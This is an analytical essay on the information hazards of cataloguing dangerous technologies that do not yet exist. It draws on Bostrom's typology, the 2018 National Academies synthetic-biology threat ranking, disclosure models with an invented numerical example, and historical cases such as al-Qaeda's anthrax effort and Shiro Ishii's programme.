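# Information hazards of cataloguing dangerous technologies before they exist

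## What is an information hazard, and how can a list of future dangers be one?

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), and biosecurity researchers in particular have since adopted it. It covers both film spoilers and bomb blueprints. A catalogue of future dangers is one of the harder cases. Here, a catalogue means any organised list or ranking of dangerous technologies, official or not, that includes ones nobody has built. Governments and scientists compile these catalogues so that defences can be ready in time, but attackers can read them too.

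A ranking that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 2010s illustrates the difficulty. For its Chemical and Biological Defense Program, the department asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to assess how much concern various advances in synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) deserved. A 13-member committee led by the microbiologist Michael Imperiale published its report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, in June 2018. The report centred on a chart with five tiers of concern. According to *New report spotlights top synthetic biology threats*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the top tier included re-creating known viruses, and the lowest included changing the human genome with gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a population).

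According to Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018), the committee ranked each capability by how usable the technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the damage. Anyone planning an attack would ask much the same questions.

The committee recognized part of the problem. It kept classified material out of its deliberations so that a wider community could join the discussion, and the National Academies described the misuses in the published version as "neither comprehensive nor enabling" in their level of detail. Nobody could build anything from the chart, but a reader could still learn which options 13 specialists found most worrying. Limiting technical detail couldn't remove that information, because the Defense Department had asked for the ranking.

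### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom's definition covers both the actual and the possible spread of information, but excludes false information, which can do harm in more obvious ways. Convergence Analysis, a research group, explains that the harm need not fall on the person who learns the information, although people sometimes use the term as if it did. The group also explains that a risk of harm is enough, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. It suggests the term "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, so that "information hazard" does not apply to all of biology.

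Bostrom described six ways information could carry risk, and three matter most for catalogues. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the design of a bomb. Soviet spies stole information of this kind from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. When the United States used the bomb in 1945, every government learned that such a weapon works, which was useful to any government deciding whether to try building one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 essay on technologies that could devastate civilisation, Bostrom estimates that espionage gave the Soviet Union the bomb a year or two sooner than it would otherwise have built one.

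An attention hazard can do harm without revealing any secret. Suppose a local newspaper lists the ten houses in town with the weakest front-door locks. Every lock is visible from the pavement, so a patient burglar could have found them all, but the list still makes burglary easier. Bostrom's example comes from defence planning. If officials talk mainly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. He thought it was a mistake to assume that an idea can do no further harm once it is public.

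A catalogue without technical detail carries little data hazard, but it carries an idea hazard when an entry is new to the reader, and nearly always some attention hazard, since people compile catalogues to draw attention to what is in them. Narrower definitions can miss these hazards. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, adopts Bostrom's definition but singles out the "information hazard of concern", which it defines as information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture or national security, among other things. A genetic sequence can meet that test, but a line in a ranked chart probably cannot, because the reader would still have all the work to do. The chart may still affect which work the reader chooses to do.

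### The search argument

Bostrom takes attention hazards seriously because they can narrow an attacker's search. There are countless ways to do harm, but most would fail or achieve little, and an attacker must spend time and money to find out which. Pointing to a small set of especially potent options saves the attacker most of that time and money.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker can think of 200 options, only one of which would work, and needs three months to check each. Checking them in random order would take about 100 attempts on average, or 25 years. If somebody publishes a list of the ten most dangerous options and the workable one is on it, the average falls to 5.5 attempts, or a little under a year and a half. If the list is ranked and the workable option is first, the attacker needs only three months.

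If the compilers mistakenly left out the workable option, an attacker who trusts the list wastes two and a half years on the options it includes. So the better defenders are at identifying their own greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary, and a defence ministry cannot reasonably solve this by asking for a less accurate ranking.

The National Academies stressed that the 2018 chart was not a threat assessment, because the committee had seen no intelligence about who might attack, or with what intentions and resources. The Defense Department could add that information later from classified sources. But it is also the part of an assessment that an attacker could supply most easily, because an attacker already knows its own intentions and resources.

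The argument's strength depends on whether finding the option is what holds attackers back. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two situations. If the attackers are few and highly sophisticated, they have probably found the easy ideas already or soon will, so defenders can share those ideas widely with little risk. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even an easy idea is risky, because a lot of them would never think of it themselves. Other obstacles remain whatever anyone publishes. Only something like a state can use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. My invented attacker with 200 options and three months for each is therefore a fair model of only some adversaries.

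Trying to stop such lists from appearing can make the problem worse, because, as Bostrom points out, clumsy suppression draws attention to the secret. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues argue similarly that a loud, late quarrel over whether to release a scientific result publicises it and shows attackers which approaches the experts consider particularly dangerous.

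Persuading people quietly is not much easier. In a thought experiment, Bostrom has the physicist Leo Szilard discover in the 1930s that anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with everyday materials. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the discovery further.

People who catalogue risks can also add to them, since a researcher who has a good idea will want to share it. Bostrom accepted that work on existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, might do more harm than good, though he hoped and on balance believed otherwise. In his later essay, he remarked that risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to some countermeasure. A catalogue that nobody acts on therefore gives attackers pointers without reducing the risk. Still, he thought that in many cases the best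 response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because information does so much good. How to weigh that good against the help to attackers is a separate problem.

### What a catalogue adds to a single warning

Unlike a single warning, a catalogue shows readers how each possible danger compares with the others, and this comparison is the main reason for compiling it. The National Academies argued that a fixed framework makes the reasons behind each judgement visible and keeps judgements consistent, so that officials can compare assessments by different analysts or from different years. The framework also lets officials identify bottlenecks, the technical barriers whose removal would raise the level of concern. Defenders would want to monitor these barriers, but an attacker reading the same catalogue would treat them as problems to solve.

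A structured list also helps make the catalogue complete. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a grid for describing people who might misuse AI models, with a field for every attribute. The format "renders omissions visible", so analysts have to consider dimensions that had not seemed important to them. A grid of weapons would reveal omissions in the same way, but its empty cells would also give readers ideas for new weapons.

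Catalogues go out of date, too. Imperiale told The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, that the 2018 ranking was "just a snapshot" of current capabilities (*Michigan led report details dangers synthetic biology*). Regular updates keep a catalogue useful to defenders, but when an entry moves up a tier between editions, readers also learn that something in the underlying science has changed, and they can look for it.

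The most ambitious version of the idea comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Bostrom had compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković responds that researchers should first map the whole tree of possible technologies, so that they can identify the black balls and, with luck, avoid drawing them. He discusses at length whether such a map is feasible. He also devotes a full section to people who would like to destroy civilisation, but oddly does not consider who else might read the map.

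Existing catalogues are more modest, and they differ in how finely they divide up dangers. Official risk registers, the lists that governments and international bodies keep of what could go wrong, are among the coarsest. *What could go wrong?*, a newsletter article on existential risk, describes a 2023 study for the United Nations disaster-risk office that started from 302 hazards and picked out ten that could escalate into global catastrophe. Expert horizon scans, in which specialists look ahead for emerging dangers, can be just as broad. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and the five most severe included "competitive dynamics"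 and "false information", which are too broad to shorten anyone's search for a dangerous technology.

Control lists are much more specific. They name the items that people may not hold or export without permission, as the US list of select agents and toxins does for dangerous pathogens. Most of these items already exist, so a control list is a catalogue in the sense used here only where it includes technology that does not exist yet. Officials are under pressure to look ahead. *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (Axios, 2018) quotes Patrick Boyle, a member of the 2018 committee, as saying that the government "can't simply rely on list-based methods" to track every potential agent. The committee instead thought in terms of capabilities, including ones that do not look plausible yet.

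Some newer catalogues of dangers come from tests of AI models. To find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, or would use a dangerous capability if it had one, testers must first write down what counts as dangerous. *PropensityBench* (2025) lists 30 dangerous capabilities in four domains, chosen partly because future models could feasibly acquire them. It takes abstract categories from earlier work on biological and chemical security and refines them into "concrete, fine-grained capabilities". Testers need that precision because they can't score a model on "biological risk" in general. The same precision helps attackers, so the catalogues that are most useful for measurement also tend to carry the larger attention hazard.

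Fiction can pose the same hazard, although it isn't compiled as a list. H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel, and Ćirković says the book helped inspire the real Szilard when he conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

### Misuse and accident

The search argument applies only when someone is searching, and many of the dangers that a catalogue might contain don't require such a person. Bostrom separates technologies that would let a few malicious people cause mass destruction from technologies with a hidden flaw that leads to disaster even though everyone means well. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about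 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one ingredient. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom comments that we were lucky that the second calculation was wrong and not the first.

The people who might cause an accident have the most reason to read a warning about it. Lewis and colleagues note that withholding information raises the chance that well-intentioned people will misuse something by accident. A catalogue of accidents would be fairly safe to publish if nobody could cause them on purpose. But somebody may be able to, and then the entry that warns careful readers can also give that person the idea.

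Australian researchers faced this problem in 2001. While looking for a way to control mouse populations, they altered the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. They published their results, and the Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise do similar work without realising what it could create. Some critics thought the paper should never have appeared, because they feared that someone might deliberately alter smallpox in a similar way.

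## How can the gain to defenders be weighed against the help to attackers?

The main question in the mousepox dispute was whether the paper's value as a warning outweighed the help it might give an attacker. A catalogue's compilers have to answer the same question for every entry, before anyone knows whether the technology will work.

### What each side gains

Defenders mainly gain time. The mousepox paper suggested that vaccination alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus, and according to Lewis and colleagues, some experts think the paper helped biosecurity by prompting work on drugs. A catalogue could prompt such work before anyone runs the experiment.

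A catalogue could also steer funders away from a dangerous experiment. In 2011 two laboratories found that H5N1 bird flu could become contagious between mammals. Governments, the World Health Organization and scientific societies then argued over papers that had already been written, and new rules for vetting such proposals before funding them came only afterwards. Supporters of the research said it would also help surveillance teams by showing them which mutations to look for. H5N1 had killed more than half of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections since 2003.

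Norms are easier to agree on before people's careers and companies depend on a technology. In 1974, soon after the first experiments that spliced foreign DNA into bacteria, scientists called for a voluntary pause on some of this work. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* recounts that they then held a conference at Asilomar, California, and concluded that the research should proceed under strict guidelines. Few people had money to lose, because the biotechnology industry had barely begun.

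Once an industry exists, a public warning can push it to act. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should release information that terrorists could use. Shapiro and Siegel point out that owners of chemical plants spend too little on protection because, after an attack, they would pay for repairs but not for most of the harm to neighbours. Public reports by the US Congress's auditors on weak security at nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu published an analysis of how bioterrorists might exploit weaknesses in the US milk supply, months after briefing officials and the industry. Health officials tried to block publication because it might help attackers. Shapiro and Siegel observe that this objection made sense only if the industry still hadn't fixed the problem.

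A catalogue gives attackers a target, some evidence that it is feasible, and a ranking that helps them choose where to start. It can't prove that an unbuilt technology is feasible, as the 1945 explosions did for the atomic bomb. It can only report that experts think the technology would probably work, but that may be enough to win a budget. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) traces how a new capability, such as cloning someone's voice, leads to harm. Malicious people must become aware of it, then get it working, then find it useful enough to keep using. Awareness includes persuading whoever controls the money. A scammer who sees the point of voice cloning may still have to convince a boss, and support from an authoritative outside source, such as an official catalogue, makes that easier.

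The same publicity often helps both defenders and attackers. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that researchers can reduce attention hazards by being careful about what they tell journalists, but telephone companies may not pay for protection against voice cloning until the public is worried about it. Similarly, a biosecurity expert interviewed for *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that experts have to talk about biological threats to win money for defence, but without handing out recipes.

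Withholding information can also hinder defenders. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Earlier disclosure would probably have ended the alarm sooner.

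### Why software is a poor guide

The most systematic attempt to sort these considerations came out of a dispute about AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students replicated GPT-2 and released their version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile.

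Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought both sides relied too heavily on one field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they asked whether publishing a piece of research would increase or reduce deliberate misuse on balance, and listed what the answer depends on.

How much a publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would have got the idea anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". It also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. They must notice the publication and understand it, and they may still need a lot of money and skill that it does not supply. Publication therefore helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are capable enough to apply an idea but not to have had it themselves. Where that zone lies depends on the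 kind of information. Computer code helps people who couldn't have written it, while a deep scientific insight may help even very capable groups.

Whether people would have learned of a danger anyway matters as much for defenders as for attackers, because a warning doesn't help defenders who already know. The benefit of a warning then depends on how many people will start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

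Scientists often say that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this argument out. They reply that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

Software does well on nearly all of these tests. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Finding a flaw is also easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well find a given flaw anyway. People who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish later, typically after 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for this to work: attackers must not already know the flaw, the manufacturer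 must fix it before anyone else is likely to find it, and attackers must need time to work out the flaw from the fix. AI is now making all three less likely to hold.

In other fields, the balance is much less favourable to defenders. Learning about a dangerous virus doesn't guarantee a defence against it, and decades of effort have not produced a vaccine against HIV. Oil facilities are hard to defend against drones, which can approach from many directions and hit many parts of a site. In 2003 a computer-security researcher, Matt Blaze, showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe's starkest example is nuclear engineering. Publishing uranium-enrichment methods in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy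 each other's cities, but it would not have helped either country build bunkers.

Disclosure can help attackers even in software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. But according to a summary on an LSE blog, the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner, presumably as countermeasures arrived. A software company that expects thousands of small attacks can tolerate that trade-off, but it would be terrible for a weapon that could start a pandemic, since the first attack might do most of the damage.

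### Swire's model

The legal scholar Peter Swire had noticed a similar clash of habits. Programmers say that there is "no security through obscurity", while a wartime slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles the two by asking how much disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases:

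| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The programmers' slogan fits the open-source case, and the wartime slogan the military one. Most catalogue entries worth arguing about would belong under information sharing if a defence is possible, and under the military case otherwise.

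The balance depends largely on whether attackers can try again. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom, which may well stop the first trespasser. But the trespasser's friends will walk around it, and if they post its location online, so will everyone else. Hackers can attack a popular program thousands of times with almost no effort, so hiding how it works achieves little. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, summarises the other half of Swire's argument, that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

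Testing an idea for an unbuilt weapon usually takes much more effort than running a program again. The hypothetical attacker with 200 options, for example, needed three months to check each one. Swire's reasoning about repeated attacks therefore favours keeping such ideas quiet, but his reasoning about defenders may favour publishing them. He concludes that disclosure does more good when defenders are numerous, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when no commander can order them to act. Those who would have to respond to a new pathogen fit that description fairly well, since they include hospitals, vaccine companies and health ministries all over the world.

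### An illustration with numbers

Lists and tables show what to consider, but not when one consideration outweighs another. A small model can help with that. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose an analyst has thought of a weapon that nobody else has thought of, and must either publish the idea now or tell nobody. The outcome to avoid is an undefended attack within a horizon of H years. The other quantities are:

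- λ, the rediscovery rate, which is roughly the yearly chance that attackers come up with an unpublished idea themselves;
- b, the build time, or how many years attackers need to get from the idea to a working weapon;
- d, the defence time, or how many years defenders need to get from a warning to a working defence;
- a, the chance that publication alone alerts attackers at once.

If the rediscovery rate is constant, the chance that attackers do not find the idea in t years is e^(−λt). When the analyst stays silent, nobody prepares a defence, so any attack is undefended. To attack before the horizon, attackers must find the idea at least b years earlier. The chance of an undefended attack is therefore

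1 − e^(−λ(H−b)).

If the analyst publishes, defenders start work immediately and finish in year d. When d ≤ b, they finish in time even if attackers start on the day of publication, so the chance is zero. When d is longer than b, attackers can win if they start in the first d − b years. With probability a, they start at once. Otherwise they may still come up with the idea during those years. The chance is

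a + (1−a)(1 − e^(−λ(d−b))).

In an example with a 20-year horizon, attackers need 5 years to build the technology, defenders need 10 years to prepare a defence, and publication has a 30% chance of alerting attackers. If the analyst is silent, attackers have 15 years to find the idea. If the analyst publishes and this alerts attackers, they start at once. Otherwise, they have to find the idea themselves within 5 years to finish building before the defence is ready.

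| Rediscovery rate | Undefended attack if silent | Undefended attack if published |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | 53% | 45% |
| λ = 0.01 | 14% | 33% |

The weapon is equally harmful in both rows, and the defence takes equally long. At the higher rate, the analyst should publish, because attackers will probably get the idea anyway and defenders need the time. At the lower rate, publishing more than doubles the danger.

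The two formulas also give a simple rule for cases in which d lies between b and H. Publication is better when

a < 1 − e^(−λ(H−d)).

The right-hand side is the chance of a rediscovery in the H − d years between completion of the defence and the horizon. In the example, that period is 10 years, and the chance is 39% at the higher rediscovery rate and just under 10% at the lower one. The 30% risk of alerting attackers falls between these, and the break-even rediscovery rate is about 3.6% a year. An analyst would therefore have to distinguish a 2% yearly chance from a 5% one, for an idea that by assumption nobody else has had. Historical cases of rediscovery, and of adversaries reacting to warnings, give only rough guidance on λ and a. AI systems that can piece ideas together from published work would raise λ.

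The build time does not appear in the rule. It affects how likely an attack is, but not which choice is better, as long as defenders need longer than attackers. In the model, the chance of an undefended attack after publication drops abruptly to zero when the defence time falls to the build time (d = b). With the lower rediscovery rate, that chance is 31% for a defence time of 6 years and zero for 5 years. Real build and defence times are uncertain, so the real change would be more gradual, but the drop shows why speeding up a defence can matter more than perfecting the decision about publication. Landolt and colleagues explain that defenders usually start out slower than attackers, at least in software, because attackers need only one working exploit, whereas defenders have to build a fix, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it.

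An analyst who follows Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about other people's publications will not count the chance that another scientist soon has the idea and publishes it. Leaving out that chance lowers λ and makes silence look better.

### When no defence is possible

If defenders can never complete a defence, publishing leaves attackers every opportunity they had before and may also alert them. In the example, publishing raises the chance of an attack from 53% to 67% at the higher rediscovery rate, and from 14% to 40% at the lower one. Whatever numbers are used, publishing cannot be better than withholding unless it does something other than prompt a defence.

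Publication might prevent attackers from ever building the weapon if scientists and funders respond to the warning by abandoning the research it depends on. To break even, publication needs a 21% chance of preventing the weapon altogether at the higher rediscovery rate, and a 65% chance at the lower rate.

Publication might also lengthen the build time, for example by leading governments to control an essential material. At the higher rate, the build time would have to rise from 5 years to about 12 for publication to do as much good as harm. At the lower rate, it would have to rise to 20 years, so that even attackers who started at once could not finish before the horizon. The catalogue entry for a technology with no possible defence therefore needs a definite plan for prevention or control, and the plan must be better if people are less likely to have the idea on their own.

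Some philosophers would not weigh the benefits against the harms. Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, imagines that someone finds a way to kill all life on Earth at once. Using it would be wrong whatever the purpose, so Müller concludes that spreading it is also wrong unless there is a further reason to do so. He sees no such reason apart from a general principle of free information, which is the principle in dispute. The model leads to the same conclusion for a complete method with no defence. But if a warning could lead to a defence or stop the research, that would be a further reason, and someone would have to estimate how likely the warning is to work.

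### What the model leaves out

The model counts an attack as either defended or undefended, but most defences are partial. A drug that saves half of the victims may be ready years before a vaccine, and publication looks better if it makes that drug available sooner. The model also assumes that there will be no defence without publication, although defenders may have the idea themselves. Shapiro and Siegel treat both sides as searching for weaknesses at the same time, and find that releasing information is often worthwhile when the government can draw on the rest of society to search faster than the terrorists can.

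Ten identical groups acting independently make an attack more likely whether or not the idea is published, but they don't change the rule for deciding whether to publish. Differences between attackers can change the decision. Suppose that, alongside the attackers at the higher rediscovery rate, there is a less capable group that would never think of the weapon itself, but has a 15% chance of acting on a published idea and could build the weapon just as quickly. The chance of an undefended attack after publication rises from 45% to 54%, while the chance without publication stays at 53%, so publishing is no longer the better choice.

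In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a fuller model of this kind for the release of AI models that anyone can download. Sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic ones and defenders each have their own chance of getting a substitute elsewhere. In the baseline case, sophisticated adversaries find one in about 1.05 years on average and defenders in about 1.43, so withholding the AI model delays defenders longer than the adversaries it is meant to stop. Withholding does work against opportunists, who may have almost no other route. Controlled access, early access for defenders and two kinds of open release each come out best under some assumptions, and Commey doesn't conclude that release is generally right. The results depend strongly on the range of starting values.

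There are also options between publishing everything and telling nobody. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop held that year, where participants favoured sharing general findings widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive.

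The model also doesn't measure how bad an attack would be. RAND's biosecurity centre tries to include this in its publication decisions. Under its *Living Framework*, researchers answer up to 26 questions and score both the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. The average scores place the project on a five-by-five grid, which determines the recommendation. For instance, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 may go ahead, but the team should publish its results without the methods or sensitive data. The *Living Framework* says that such a grid works worst for unlikely catastrophes, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same score even though one is a hundred times the other. It recommends calculating expected harm more directly in those cases, which would include many entries in a catalogue of future dangers.

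Another limitation of the grid is that only the risks of publishing receive a score. Researchers describe the benefits in words, and the leadership considers them, but nobody has to estimate the chance of an undefended attack if the centre doesn't publish. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. That seems right when publication would create the hazard, but if the hazard is already on its way, publishing may be more cautious than staying silent.

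Accidents do not fit the model either, because they can happen without anyone being alerted. A warning can lead scientists to make the technology itself safer, and Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that scientists could sometimes delay publication until they have done so. When the only risk is an accident, unlike in the mousepox case, the alerting chance a is close to zero, and publishing is almost always better.

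Finally, openness has benefits unrelated to security. Shevlane and Dafoe mention economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control over research, and they warn that their framework should be only one input to a decision. Shapiro and Siegel argue that if openness is sometimes best on counterterrorism grounds alone, the public's right to know strengthens the case for it. Officials, however, appeared to be moving toward more restriction. Of the 186 US homeland-security officials Shapiro and Siegel surveyed, 67% said the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000, and only five people said it had decreased.

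## Have public warnings led adversaries to new weapons?

Officials who restrict unclassified information assume that adversaries read it and act on it. The model above includes a similar assumption, that publication has some chance, a, of alerting attackers. The historical evidence for these assumptions consists of a few cases that people often retell, seldom checking them.

Four questions help in checking a claim that a public warning led an adversary to a new weapon: what people said in public, what evidence there is that the adversary noticed, whether other causes would have been enough to start the programme, and whether a usable weapon followed. The last two matter because an adversary may notice a warning about a weapon it was going to build anyway, or may start a programme because of the warning and never produce a usable weapon.

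### Al-Qaeda's reading

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book on biological and chemical weapons that he had nearly finished. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons, despite their extreme danger, only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The message was on a computer that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in late 2001.

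No other case has evidence this direct. Zawahiri, an al-Qaeda leader, wrote privately to a colleague that his enemies' warnings had first caught his interest. He had no obvious reason to pretend that al-Qaeda had been slow to notice. The warnings he described were an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since they drew his attention to the weapons without giving away any secret. Zawahiri went on to consider how destructive the weapons were and how hard it was to defend against them, two factors that the National Academies' committee also considered when it drew up its ranking two decades later.

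The programme that followed was tiny, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. It began in May 1999 under a code name meaning "yogurt". Zawahiri recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government microbiologist, who travelled to Europe, failed to obtain what he needed and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. The American invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

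The two accounts differ on how close the group came to a usable weapon, though neither describes one. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained strains of anthrax and that only the invasion stopped them. Sufaat had told al-Qaeda's leaders that his work was succeeding, but he was not a neutral judge. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes a series of failures, but adds that a US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had estimated.

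It is harder to say whether al-Qaeda would have become interested anyway. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traced its interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The interest may have begun earlier, because al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in 1993 or 1994. Harmouch puts the price at $1.5 million, hundreds of times the later budget for biological weapons. Western warnings may therefore explain why al-Qaeda added biological weapons to its search, a fairly cheap addition judging by the budget, but they can't explain why it wanted to kill people on a large scale or why it looked beyond ordinary explosives.

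The warnings also seem to have misled him, because anthrax was not simple to produce, at least for the people al-Qaeda managed to recruit. Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes Milton Leitenberg, a biological-weapons researcher at the University of Maryland, who wrote that the risk of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" over the previous decade. An exaggerated warning, like a list with the wrong entries, can lead an attacker to waste time on a weapon it cannot build. Al-Qaeda lost about two years and very little money this way. Relying on that effect would be reckless, since a richer group with better scientists might have got further.

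### The bag of sugar

Zawahiri didn't say which warnings he meant. The usual suggestion is a television interview on 16 November 1997, in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. The Combating Terrorism Center article, citing Leitenberg's work, suggests Cohen's warning only as a possibility. It also reports an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag turned up in Afghanistan.

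If the photograph was there, someone in Afghanistan had noticed the broadcast, but that person may not have been Zawahiri, and it may have happened after he made his decision. He wrote 17 months after the interview and complained of repeated statements, so he was probably reacting to general American alarm about germ weapons. Cohen's interview was the most memorable example of that alarm, but events would probably have been much the same without it.

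A wave of anthrax hoaxes followed in the United States in 1998 and 1999. News coverage very likely taught hoaxers what to write on an envelope, but there is no good evidence that Cohen's interview did, and the timing fits poorly. In April 1997, seven months before the interview, a package with a label suggesting anthrax had already closed streets around a Jewish organisation's headquarters in Washington. In February 1998, just before the hoaxes multiplied, it was national news when the FBI arrested a man near Las Vegas on suspicion of possessing anthrax, which turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain.

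### Shiro Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of chemical weapons, which had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. It also banned "bacteriological methods of warfare", which hardly existed, so that part of the protocol resembled an entry in a catalogue of future weapons. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, is supposed to have read about the ban in the late 1920s and concluded that governments would not have bothered to outlaw a weapon that did not work.

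The weapons programme that followed makes this by far the most harmful of the cases here. Ishii built a research complex near Harbin, in occupied Manchuria, where his staff killed perhaps 3,000 prisoners in experiments. From 1940 his unit also spread disease in several Chinese cities.

The evidence that the Protocol prompted it is much thinner. The Japanese destroyed many of the unit's records in 1945, and there is no counterpart to Zawahiri's message, which was written to a colleague at the time. The story of Ishii's reasoning rests on later recollection. The inference is a natural one, which makes the story plausible but also makes the reasoning easy for someone to add in hindsight.

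Ishii's former colleagues gave other motives at a Soviet trial in Khabarovsk in 1949. One testified that Ishii returned from a tour of Europe saying that the great powers were preparing for germ warfare and Japan must not fall behind. Another recalled him arguing that Japan lacked the metals to compete in ordinary weapons and needed a new kind. The Soviet prosecutors had political aims, and Ishii may have told different people whatever would persuade them. But even without a treaty, an ambitious officer whose army was short of resources and faced a hostile Soviet Union had reason to find the idea attractive.

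If Ishii did report preparations all over Europe, he was mostly wrong. Only the Soviet Union, and possibly France, had a biological weapons programme in 1928, according to slides on the history of the Soviet programme from a University of Maryland research centre (CISSM, 2013).

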